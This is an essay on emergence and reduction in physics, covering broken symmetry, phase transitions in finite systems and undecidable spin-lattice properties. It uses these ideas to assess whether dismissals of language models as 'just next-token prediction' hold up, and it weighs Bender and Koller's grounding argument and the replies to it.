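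Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved results of this kind for a magnet whose spins update one at a time, at random. Above Tc, the number of updates needed before the starting arrangement no longer matters grows as N log N, slightly faster than N. At Tc it grows as N to the power 3/2, and below Tc it grows at least exponentially. When they kept the magnetization from changing sign, the number grew as N log N even below Tc. So below Tc the spins rearrange quickly within either state, and only switching between the two states is slow.

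A large number of spins is not enough by itself. Ernst Ising, for whom the model is named, found that spins arranged in a single line have no phase transition, even though the mean-field equation predicts magnetism for them. A line can reverse when a single break between an "up" stretch and a "down" stretch travels from one end to the other, and the break takes the same energy to create in a line of ten spins as in a line of ten billion. In two or three dimensions, the boundary between "up" and "down" regions has to extend across the whole material, so the energy barrier to reversal is higher in a bigger magnet.

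### The large-N limit

The standard way to calculate a magnet's average magnetization in thermal equilibrium is to add up the magnetization of every possible arrangement, weighted by its probability. In a magnet of any finite size, every arrangement has a reversed counterpart with the same energy and therefore the same probability, so the two cancel. The average is then exactly zero at every temperature, which, taken literally, would mean that no magnet has a north pole.

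The calculation goes wrong for real magnets because it includes reversals that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Physicists get the right answer by adding a weak outside field, taking N to infinity, and only then reducing the field to zero. The model magnet at 0.9 Tc then keeps a magnetization of 0.53 in the field's direction, whereas removing the field before taking N to infinity gives zero. The first order describes a large magnet better because some stray field is always present. In a magnet of 10²² spins, a field that changes each spin's energy by only a billionth of kT favours one direction by a factor of about e to the power of ten trillion.

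Beekman and colleagues compare this to balancing a pencil on its point. A perfectly upright pencil would stand however sharp it was, but the sharper the point, the smaller the tilt that brings it down. They also consider a cubic centimetre of iron. The laws are the same everywhere, so the lowest-energy state of an undisturbed crystal is spread evenly over all of space. Yet a restoring force of 10⁻²¹ newtons per centimetre of displacement, about the weakest that anyone could measure, would confine the crystal's centre to a region a hundred times smaller than the spacing between its atoms.

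The large-N limit also makes a phase transition mathematically sharp. Kadanoff explains that the properties of a finite magnet come from a sum of finitely many smooth terms, which is itself smooth. Only an infinite sum can have a corner or a jump. In a large finite magnet, the change at Tc is extremely steep but would look like a smooth curve under enough magnification. As late as 1937, physicists at a meeting argued over whether the standard theory could produce a sharp transition at all, and the chairman put the question to a vote. The next section discusses whether the infinite limit describes something real or is only a convenience, which affects how much Anderson's argument proves.

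### Rigidity and superconductivity

A large body with a broken symmetry has properties that its parts lack, and rigidity is the most familiar. Pushing one side of a chair moves atoms on the other side, about a billion atoms away, which Sethna thinks should surprise people more than it does. The atoms have their lowest energy when they keep fixed distances from one another. Moving them all together takes no energy, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, but moving only some of them takes energy, so the chair responds to a push as a whole.

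A slow ripple in the atoms' positions is nearly the same as moving them all together, so it takes very little energy. Such ripples are sound waves. They arise this way only when the broken symmetry is continuous, such as symmetry under a shift by any distance. The model magnet has just two states, up and down, so it has no such waves.

Anderson regarded superconductivity as the most spectacular broken symmetry in ordinary matter. It appears in some metals below a certain temperature. The 1957 explanation, which ended the 30-year wait, is that electrons form pairs, and a large fraction of the pairs share a single quantum state. The order parameter is a complex number, which has a size and an angle. The laws of physics are the same for every angle, but the pairs throughout a piece of superconductor all have the same one. A current in a superconductor persists because slowing it would take a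 coordinated change in an enormous number of electrons, just as bending a chair would mean moving an enormous number of atoms together.

Nobody could have seen this order parameter in a picture of the metal, the way one can see the rows of atoms in a crystal. It also needs many atoms. According to McKenzie, a small cluster of tin atoms already shows an effect of pairing in its energy levels, but it doesn't superconduct as a block of tin does. The 30 years are weaker evidence than they first appear, because physicists were also developing the mathematics for large numbers of interacting electrons during that time. But the difficulty continued after 1957. McKenzie notes that physicists failed to predict several later families of superconductors, and that calculated transition temperatures are often wrong by around 50 percent even for the simpler materials.

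### The shape of a nucleus

An atomic nucleus has at most about 300 protons and neutrons, which puts it between a molecule and a magnet in number of particles. Until the early 1950s, Anderson writes, physicists pictured it as a featureless round ball. They then realised, without needing any new laws of physics, that some nuclei are shaped like an American football or a plate.

Anderson thinks a nucleus's shape is so hard to derive from the known laws because three, four or ten particles whirling around one another don't define a shape. Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large nucleus would have one. Physicists instead work out what energies a large rotating football would have and look for the same pattern in the nucleus. The football's energy is proportional to J(J + 1), where J is a whole number that measures how fast it rotates. This gives 20 for J = 4 and 6 for J = 2, so the ratio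 of the two energies should be 3.33. A round, vibrating nucleus would give 2. McKenzie reports that the measured ratio rises from below 2 in the especially stable, round nuclei to about 3.3 in those furthest from them in structure.

These nuclei don't fully break the symmetry. In its lowest-energy state, a football-shaped nucleus with even numbers of protons and neutrons points in every direction equally, just as ammonia's stationary states combine both pyramids. McKenzie therefore classes the change from round to elongated nuclei as a gradual crossover rather than a true phase transition. Anderson similarly described the nucleus as "merely approaching macroscopic behavior". The need for many particles is a matter of degree. A few hundred are enough for a shape to help predict what a nucleus does, but not for the shape to settle permanently in one direction.

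### The ingredients

The full mechanism, as the magnet shows it, has five ingredients. Each can be checked in another system.

1. The laws have a symmetry. One must be able to name a change, such as reversing every spin, and show that the rules are the same before and after it. A magnet in a strong outside field fails this test, because the field already favours one direction.

2. There are many similar parts, and they interact. The state of one part has to affect the states of others. Spins that ignored one another would average zero however many there were.

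3. There are at least two distinct but equivalent stable states. The symmetry must turn one into the other, and a measurement must be able to tell them apart. Swapping the names "north" and "south" doesn't count, since it changes the description and leaves the magnet as it was.

4. The barrier between those states grows with the number of parts. The test is to measure the switching time at several sizes and see whether it rises steeply. A line of spins fails. Phosphine has a high barrier, but collecting more phosphine molecules doesn't make it any higher for each one.

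5. A new variable describes the result. It should be zero in the symmetric state and nonzero in the broken one, and it should predict what the system does without a record of every part. For the magnet, the single number m replaces a list of 10²² spins.

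## Does the physics show that construction is impossible, or only hard?

Physicists identify a phase transition by a corner or a jump in some measurable quantity. In theory, no finite number of atoms can produce either, yet the water in a kettle has a finite number of atoms and still boils. Anderson treated this as an obstacle to derivation. His "two impossible things", solving an infinite problem and applying the result to a finite system, concerned the shape of a nucleus. But he also wrote that for large systems it is "not only convenient but essential" to recognise that matter undergoes mathematically sharp transitions. If he is right, someone who starts from the laws for a finite number of molecules can't derive boiling, and the constructionist hypothesis fails for a kettle of water.

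### How a smooth curve becomes a jump

Consider a magnet so cold that all N of its spins point the same way. It has two possible arrangements, all up and all down. In an outside field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature, its average magnetization per spin is

m = tanh(Nh)

With N = 1, this is the earlier formula for a single spin. In a field of 0.001, a single spin averages 0.001, a magnet of 1,000 spins averages 0.76, and one of 10,000 spins averages more than 0.99999999. The curve gets steeper as N increases, but for any finite N it is smooth and passes through zero. Only an infinite magnet jumps from −1 to +1 as the field changes direction.

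In 1952 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang found where such jumps come from. A system's equilibrium properties follow from its partition function, a sum with one term for each arrangement of the parts. For the cold magnet, apart from a smooth factor, the sum is 1 + zᴺ, where z = e²ʰ. The free energy depends on the logarithm of this sum, so it can have a singularity (a corner or a jump) only where the sum is zero. The sum is never zero in a real magnet, because z is positive in any real field.

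If z can be a complex number, however, the sum has N zeros, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The nearest are about π/N from z = 1, which represents zero field. With 10,000 spins, that distance is about 0.0003. The zeros get closer to z = 1 as the magnet grows, but they reach it only in the limit as N goes to infinity.

### Can a finite kettle boil?

Mainwood discusses four plausible statements that the philosopher Craig Callender collected in 2001:

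- Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions.
- Real systems have a finite number of parts.
- A phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity.
- Real systems undergo phase transitions.

They can't all be true, because the partition function of a finite system has no singularities. Mainwood found writers who had rejected each one.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine held that existing theories don't fully describe phase transitions and that new laws appear in large systems. That would make construction impossible. But phase transitions are puzzling only because statistical mechanics predicts them so well, so it is strange to conclude that the theory doesn't cover them.

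The philosopher Robert Batterman came close to denying that real systems are finite when he wrote in 2005 of "genuine physical discontinuities", but *Less is Different* also quotes his later statement that the water in a kettle consists of finitely many molecules. Mainwood argues against locating the infinity that a singularity requires in the kettle's surroundings, such as the electromagnetic field. If two kettles stand side by side and only one is boiling, the singularity has to belong to that one, and surroundings that both kettles share don't explain why. Boiling also doesn't require a true jump, because it takes time and the density of the water can pass through intermediate values.

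Kadanoff wrote in a textbook that finite systems have no phase transitions. Mainwood takes this as a choice about how to use the term "phase transition", since physicists presumably accept that the finite amount of water in a kettle boils.

Callender himself dropped the requirement of a singularity. Requiring a very steep change instead would not be enough, because some steep changes are not phase transitions. At low temperatures, for example, the magnetization of a long line of spins changes steeply near zero field, but the curve stays smooth however long the line is.

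Mainwood proposes that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity. The water in a kettle can then boil even though its own free energy is smooth. Read literally, the definition also allows a phase transition in four spins arranged in a square. Mainwood is willing to accept that, but adds that anyone who isn't can also require the system to be large or the change to be steep.

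This seems to make the boiling of a real kettle depend on an imaginary one. Mainwood replies that the relevant facts are all about the real kettle and that the infinite model is a concise way to state them. He compares it to the philosopher David Lewis's example of describing Buenos Aires as a Spanish-speaking Sydney to an Australian who has never left home. A film a few atoms thick is a harder case, because its infinite counterpart could be a flat sheet or a solid block, and the two can have different transitions. Real films can behave like a block at first and then like a sheet as they get closer to the transition.

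Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, instead treat transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities", which they identify by checking whether the properties of larger and larger systems converge towards those of an infinite system. On either account, the need for a limit doesn't show that boiling can't be derived.

### Deriving something new

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Less is Different* that physicists can deduce new behaviour by taking the large-N limit. Although a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises, the behaviour is new compared with that of finite systems. For example, the cold magnet's jump follows from tanh(Nh) in this limit, but no finite magnet has such a jump.

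He also argues that a weaker form of the novelty appears before the limit, and that only this form is "physically real". Unlike a single spin, a magnet of 10,000 spins already reverses almost completely in response to a tiny change of field. The infinite magnet seems mysterious only if we ask whether the curve of magnetization against field has a jump, which it does only when N is infinite. In any fixed nonzero field, the magnetization approaches its infinite-N value as N grows.

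For magnets, then, physicists can do both of the things Anderson called impossible. Infinite problems are often easier to solve than large finite ones, and Lars Onsager solved the infinite two-dimensional magnet (without an outside field) in 1944. Physicists can also work out when the infinite answer applies to a finite sample. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, explain this using the correlation length, the typical distance over which the parts of a system fluctuate together. It grows as the system approaches certain transitions, including the loss of magnetism at Tc. The sample behaves as if it were infinite until the correlation length is about the size of the sample. By a rough calculation, that happens in a magnet a centimetre across only when the temperature is within about one part in a trillion of Tc, far closer than anyone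 could measure. Even small computer models can come very close to the infinite result, and Mainwood mentions simulations that do so with only ten spins along each side.

The nucleus is a less favourable case because its protons repel one another electrically, and physicists have to leave out that repulsion even to imagine an infinite nucleus. Butterfield and Bouatta concede that most systems don't have a well-defined large-N limit.

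### Norton's two pairs of levels

Philosophers still disagree about whether phase transitions are a success for reduction or a clear case of emergence. Norton (2013), in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, thinks that both sides are right, because they are comparing different levels of description. He distinguishes three:

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
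| Few particles | One or a few molecules or spins |
| Many particles | All the molecules or spins together, still one by one |
| Thermodynamics | The whole system, in terms such as temperature and pressure |

Philosophers usually compare theories, so they ask whether thermodynamics follows from the theory of many particles. Norton says it does, if we accept a close substitute for the original thermodynamics. For instance, the entropy of a closed system can never fall according to thermodynamics, but the theory of many particles implies only that a fall is extremely unlikely.

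Physicists derive critical exponents using a kind of coarse-graining called the renormalization group. In one version, they divide a grid of spins into blocks of nine and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do. They then work out which interactions between the new spins would give the same large-scale behaviour, and repeat the process. At the critical temperature, the interactions eventually stop changing from one round to the next, and the exponents follow from how slightly different interactions change in each round.

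Condensed matter physicists usually ask instead whether the behaviour of many particles follows from the behaviour of a few. Norton says it doesn't for phase transitions. His evidence is the failure of the mean-field approximation, which follows only one spin in detail. It predicts that magnetization fades as the square root of the difference from the transition temperature, an exponent of 1/2. The correct exponent is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three. The approximation leaves out fluctuations, which matter most near the transition.

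The few-to-many step does work for an ideal gas. Take a cube-shaped box with sides of length L, containing one molecule of mass M that moves back and forth at speed v. The molecule hits a given wall every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum 2Mv each time, so the average force is Mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of Mv²/V, where V is the volume. The average of Mv² at temperature T is kT, so one molecule contributes a pressure of kT/V. For N molecules, multiply by N:

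p = NkT/V

Multiplication works because the molecules of an ideal gas don't affect one another. Real molecules attract and repel one another, which is why a real gas can condense into a liquid. Norton's other examples of success include ordinary chemistry. Two molecules of hydrogen react with one of oxygen to make two of water, and chemists routinely scale this up by a factor of 6 × 10²³.

Anderson's words fit Norton's account well, since he denied that large collections could be understood by "simple extrapolation" from a few particles. But a failure of extrapolation doesn't refute the constructionist hypothesis, because the behaviour of a few particles is different from the laws they obey. Two spins are enough to reveal the model magnet's only rule. Anyone who applies that rule to every pair in a large grid, and adds up the arrangements, can derive the phase transition. The derivation does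 need statistical mechanics, which physicists developed when they already knew a great deal about heat.

Earlier claims that something can't be derived are a reason for caution. Norton quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 that nobody could deduce the behaviour of common salt from complete knowledge of how sodium and chlorine behave separately or in other compounds. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds.

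### A computer inside a magnet

A proof that construction is impossible would have to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) gave such a proof for an infinite flat grid of spins, each with the value 0 or 1. As in the model magnet, the energy is a sum of terms for single spins and for pairs of neighbours, but here the strengths of these terms vary within a block that repeats across the grid. They asked what the grid looks like in its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy.

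By choosing the strengths, a designer can make a ground state perform a calculation. Suppose that three spins x, y and z have the energy

E = 3 − 2x − 2y − 3z + xy + 2xz + 2yz

| x | y | Energy if z = 0 | Energy if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the lowest energy, z is 0 if x and y are both 1, and otherwise z is 1. Engineers call this operation NAND, and with enough copies of it they can build the logic of any digital computer.

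Gu and colleagues combine these blocks of spins into a cellular automaton, a line of cells that all update at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Each successive row of blocks performs one update, so the ground state of the grid records the automaton's complete history. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting state.

Some cellular automata with very simple rules can run any computer program, so a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 applies to them. He showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written a tester that could. They could then write a second program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about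 that program. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

Gu and colleagues then make the magnetization depend on the program's behaviour. They add large blocks of spins that all match the automaton's signal at that point, either 1 or 0. If these blocks are big enough, the grid's magnetization depends almost entirely on the fraction of the automaton's cells that are "alive" (in state 1), averaged over its whole history. This fraction can depend on what the program does, so no algorithm can calculate the magnetization of every such grid from its interactions and edge field. Similar constructions show that the correlation length and the correlations between spins a fixed distance apart are undecidable. For each of these quantities, there is also at least one grid whose value nobody can prove.

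The result depends on the grid being infinite. For a finite grid, a computer could list every arrangement and pick the one with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists would call any finite system computable, but argue that physicists understand real matter through concepts that apply only to infinite systems, such as phase transitions. Butterfield's argument weakens this reply, because an infinite model is useful only if large finite systems behave much as it does. For the undecidable grids, there is no general rule for calculating how large a finite grid must be to behave like the infinite one. With such a rule, a computer could find the magnetization of a grid of that size and so answer the undecidable question.

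The result also depends on specially chosen interactions and a temperature of absolute zero. Gu and colleagues expect it to extend to higher temperatures but don't prove this. They note that physicists can solve many repeating grids, and speculate that the ordinary three-dimensional magnet may have resisted an exact solution because none exists. But the lack of a formula doesn't make a quantity undecidable, and physicists have calculated this magnet's transition temperature to several significant figures.

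Gu and colleagues present their theorem as strengthening Anderson's claim, but the difficulty they identify comes from computation rather than from broken symmetry, which is Anderson's mechanism. Their grid doesn't have to settle into one of several equivalent states, because the field along the edge selects the outcome.

### The spectral gap

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved a similar theorem about a question physicists already cared about. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a quantum system's ground state and the states just above it. At the lowest temperatures, a system with a gap stays in its ground state until something supplies at least that much energy, while an arbitrarily small amount can excite a system without one. The gap often closes at a phase transition, and many open problems about materials amount to asking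 whether a gap exists.

They considered an infinite flat grid of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours, and proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the grid has a gap. As in the work of Gu and colleagues, the proof encodes a computer running a program in the ground state, and the gap depends on whether the program stops. Here, though, the interactions are the same at every site, and no field along the edge supplies the program. For some grids, it is impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics that there is a gap.

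*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the theorem to a line of particles, even though lines are usually much easier to analyse than grids. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) extends undecidability beyond grids and lines, and cites proofs about phase diagrams and about whether a quantum system settles into thermal equilibrium. All these constructions need finely specified interactions, which real materials don't have. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) describes the undecidable behaviour of lines as unstable.

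The same techniques give results about finite systems, which bear more directly on the step from few particles to many. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015) describes grids whose ground state changes suddenly above a threshold size. When each particle has ten possible states, the threshold can be as large as 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴. The universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so someone could study every grid that would fit in it and get no hint of the change. But the infinite limit would then wrongly describe any grid that could exist, which is also a reason not to rely on that limit.

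### Four grades of failure

Construction can fail in at least four ways. They apply to any system with known rules, including a neural network.

| Grade of failure | The obstacle | What would overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Too costly to compute | A method exists but takes too much time or memory | A faster computer or a better method |
| Missing the right concept | Nobody knows which quantities to look for in the results | A new idea |
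| Failure of the few-to-many step | Large systems behave differently from small ones | Observing or calculating the large system itself |
| Undecidable in principle | No algorithm is right in every case | Nothing, for the class as a whole, though some cases may be easy |

Anderson's examples partly support the claim that construction takes too much computation. A magnet of only 100 spins has about 10³⁰ arrangements, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years. But the amount of computation depends on the method. Physicists can simulate much larger magnets by sampling likely arrangements instead of checking every one.

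The best-supported explanation is that a concept is missing. Anderson challenges his readers to start from quantum mechanics and predict how ammonia turns inside out, without picturing the molecule as a lopsided pyramid. No stationary state of the molecule has that shape, but the picture makes the problem manageable. The molecule has only four atoms, so size isn't the main obstacle. Likewise, he calls the discovery that nuclei can be football-shaped "simply an inspiration". His most famous case is superconductivity, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had the necessary laws.

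This kind of failure depends on who is doing the work. Anderson imagines an intelligent gaseous creature on Jupiter that might find ordinary crystals more puzzling than superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction. The failure can also end once physicists have the right idea. In 1962, Brian Josephson used the idea of broken symmetry in superconductors to predict that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier, and experiments confirmed it.

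Crystals, magnets and superconductors also support the failure of the few-to-many step, but the small molecules, which depend on a high energy barrier, don't.

None of Anderson's examples is undecidable. He wrote that the role of broken symmetry in large inanimate bodies was "now understood, at least in principle", which he could hardly have said if he thought no derivation was possible.

Whether the constructionist hypothesis is false therefore depends on what "can" means in the claim that someone can work out the behaviour of the whole. Anderson's examples are good evidence against the hypothesis if it means that scientists who know the laws will be able to do this in practice. They don't refute the weaker claim that a calculator with unlimited time and memory could do it. The only counterexamples to that version are infinite systems that mathematicians and physicists designed for the purpose.

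## Do dismissals of AI rely on the constructionist hypothesis?

A reductive dismissal is usually only a few words long. "Just next-token prediction" names a mechanism, but not the ability that the mechanism supposedly rules out. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The system is nothing but X, such as next-token prediction.
2. Nothing that is only X can do Y, such as reason or understand language.
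3. Therefore the system can't do Y.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Premise 1 is true, or close enough, if it means that X covers everything the machine does at one level of description. If it instead means that no other description of the machine is true, it already denies that the machine reasons, so a critic can't use it as evidence that the machine doesn't. The argument therefore depends on premise 2.

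### From a simple mechanism to a missing ability

Sometimes a proof supports premise 2. Taken literally, "just matrix multiplication" describes a network that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. For inputs x and y, its output is ax + by + c. Such a network can't compute whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. It would have to output 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first total would have to be 0 and the second 2, so no choice of weights and constants works.

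This proof doesn't apply to real networks because they have a nonlinear step between layers. For example, if r(z) is z for positive numbers and zero otherwise, then r(x + y) − 2r(x + y − 1) gives the right answer in all four cases.

People who dismiss AI as "just" matrix multiplication rely on how simple the mechanism is, and rarely offer a proof about reasoning. To get from that simplicity to premise 2, they must also assume that if such a mechanism could reason, someone who knew the mechanism would be able to see how. This assumption is the constructionist hypothesis applied to a computer program.

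A physicist in 1930 knew the laws that metals obey but couldn't derive superconductivity from them. The same assumption would have led that physicist to conclude that no metal superconducts, even though experimenters had observed superconductivity in 1911.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". Its example is a critic who argues that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The argument would be valid only with evidence that hammers and strings inherently can't produce harmony.

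The description "next-token predictor" is also too general to show whether a system has an ability that some next-token predictors have and others lack. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare a model trained to answer baseball questions with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg.

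### The replies

In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, Turner applies the dismissal of AI to people. He argues that a person is nothing but atoms obeying the laws of physics, a "wet bag of atoms", yet can think and remember a grandmother's kitchen, so some things made only of atoms can think. Turner cites Anderson for the idea that each level of complexity brings new concepts, and says that calling a model "just next-token prediction" is the same mistake as calling a person just a collection of atoms.

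This tests the reasoning well because it has the same form and a false conclusion. But it doesn't show whether premise 2 is true of next-token prediction. The comparison is also uneven, because "atoms" describes what a person is made of, whereas "next-token prediction" describes a model's output or its training objective. The silicon in the chips is the closer counterpart to atoms.

Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *What's in an embedding?*, compares language models with a gas. Newton's second law applies to every molecule, but physicists can't understand a gas by applying the law 10²³ times. They need temperature, pressure, entropy and the framework of statistical mechanics. Venkatasubramanian argues that, similarly, autocomplete happens at each token, but the overall behaviour of GPT-3.5 and later models is much more than autocomplete, and we need new concepts to understand it.

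The gas example supports the claim that people need new concepts better than the claim that the behaviour of large systems can't be extrapolated from that of small ones, because, as Norton showed, the pressure of an ideal gas follows from the behaviour of one molecule by simple multiplication. Venkatasubramanian also compares the thousandfold increase in parameters between GPT-1 and GPT-3.5 to the thousandfold increase in density when steam becomes water. The similar numbers are a coincidence, since condensation causes the change in density but engineers chose the number of parameters.

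His conclusion is more cautious than these comparisons. He says nobody knows enough about the models' internals "to categorically deny" that they understand anything. He credits them with practical skill like that of a cheetah, which can chase an antelope without knowing mechanics.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that next-token prediction describes the process that shaped a model, not what happens inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem is thinking about maths, not reproduction.

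Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, since a line break is a token. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a twisting curve in six dimensions and rotates such curves to compare positions, rather than recalling which token usually follows the last one.

Alexander also compares next-token prediction with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by predicting its next sensory inputs. This comparison is less secure than the one with evolution because it depends on a particular theory of the brain. Even the comparison with evolution supports only the conclusion that an objective doesn't reveal how a system meets it. Selection for survival and reproduction produced moss as well as humans who can do maths, so Alexander's further claim that the inside of an AI "probably looks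 like a world-model" needs separate evidence.

A 2023 forum post on "LLM reductionism" uses a thought experiment to distinguish an objective from what it produces. A hundred thousand isolated chimpanzees have to guess the next word in texts from the internet, and only the best 1 percent breed. Knowing the test doesn't tell us what their descendants could do after a trillion years of this selection, and the post leaves open whether their skills would work outside the test. It also grants that Emily Bender's position is more than a slogan, because she has a philosophical argument for it.

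### The argument from missing grounding

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), give a reason for premise 2 that has nothing to do with simplicity. They distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where i is an intent that the expression e can evoke. Understanding e means recovering i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which isn't a piece of language.

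They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Their argument has three steps:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. Text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn that connection.
3. Therefore a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A "hyper-intelligent" octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out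 of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick.

Bender and Koller's octopus is brilliant and can listen for as long as it likes, so their argument doesn't depend on a simple mechanism or a small amount of data. The octopus lacks grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about. Anderson's point doesn't apply to this argument. He showed that people can know a system's laws and still fail to foresee what it will do, whereas Bender and Koller say that the system never receives the information it needs. Similarly, the laws of physics alone don't determine the handedness of life's amino acids.

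*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with other colleagues, applies the argument to larger models. It holds that they succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Bender (2026) still presents the 2020 argument in talks.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna suggest replacing the term "AI" with "mathy maths" or "a racist pile of linear algebra". These phrases are part of an argument about marketing, though they look like bare dismissals. Bender and Hanna say that companies use "AI" for very different kinds of automation, from approving loans to transcribing speech, so that each seems more intelligent by association. They point out that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI.

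Their other argument is that people find it hard to read fluent text without imagining a mind behind it. This doesn't depend on the constructionist hypothesis either. It weakens one kind of evidence for understanding, the impression we get from talking to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that understanding is absent.

### How far the grounding argument reaches

The most disputed step is the claim that text contains too little information about what lies outside it. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, never sees a program run, and then has to predict what a program will output. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should produce for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it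 to identify and interpret them.

That condition seems too strong. A test might check that add(2, 3) equals 5. A language model predicts the 5 like any other token, and one way to predict it is to compute the sum. Whether training produces a model that does this is an empirical question.

Bender and Koller make the constructionist assumption again when they argue that the octopus could not keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning. Because people constantly express new intents, they say, it would have to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a predictor can only memorise, but a short rule for addition covers infinitely many sums. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, accepts that the mechanism of language models is "strikingly simple" and still argues that they infer general laws from their training text.

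Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on arithmetic by giving it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". Within six months of the test, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers.

This refutes the prediction about sums, but not the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 adds without understanding. They consider a similar reply about translation. They write that if systems that had never seen paired translations became as accurate as those that had, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Such a reply preserves the claim about meaning, but if a system can translate or add without understanding, its lack of understanding gives no reason to expect it to fail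 at those tasks.

Other critics reject the definition of meaning. The humanities essay *mapping latent spaces* points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which often had no single author with a clear purpose. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) distinguishes two senses of "understanding". It concedes that no language model can by itself carry out instructions in the world, but holds that one could in principle master language as well as a person does.

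The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller explicitly exempt models whose training adds something to plain text, such as photographs, or dialogues marked to show whether communication succeeded. Today's chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning on people's preferences and on checked answers, and many are trained on images. The 2020 argument therefore doesn't show that they can't learn meaning. A sceptic would need to argue that the extra training provides too little grounding, or the wrong kind.

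### Does the reply prove too much?

If a model deserves credit for being more than its mechanism, so do a rock and a pocket calculator. Both have properties that their smallest parts lack:

| System | Low-level description | Something its parts can't do alone | Can it reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Atoms | Remember a face | Yes |
| Rock | Atoms | Hold a rigid shape | No |
| Pocket calculator | Switches turning on and off | Multiply long numbers | No |
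| Language model | Multiplication, addition and simple functions | Write a grammatical paragraph | Disputed |

Rigidity is a standard example of broken symmetry, so by Anderson's standards a rock is a better case of "more is different" than a chatbot. But a rock doesn't think, so showing that a language model is more than next-token prediction is not enough to show that it understands what it writes.

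The reply holds in a more limited form. "A rock is just atoms, so it can't think" is a bad argument for a true conclusion, since it would apply equally to people. One better reason to deny that rocks think is that asking a rock a question doesn't change what it does. Similarly, an engineer can list a calculator's functions and show that translating French isn't among them.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a chatbot's behaviour is a reason to credit it with undemanding mental states, such as beliefs, until someone finds a reason not to. With a chatbot, they write, "we are not facing a rock or a puddle of mud", but something that converses coherently and knowledgeably about many topics. They are more cautious about consciousness. A model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything,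 so its reports are weak evidence. Here, the way developers trained the model does undercut a claim about its mind.

Anderson's argument therefore rules out inferring that a system lacks an ability because its mechanism is simple. It doesn't show that any particular ability is present. To show that one is, some people reverse premise 2 and claim that nothing could predict text so well without understanding it. This claim needs its own support as much as premise 2 does, and *NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports that language researchers disagree about it too.

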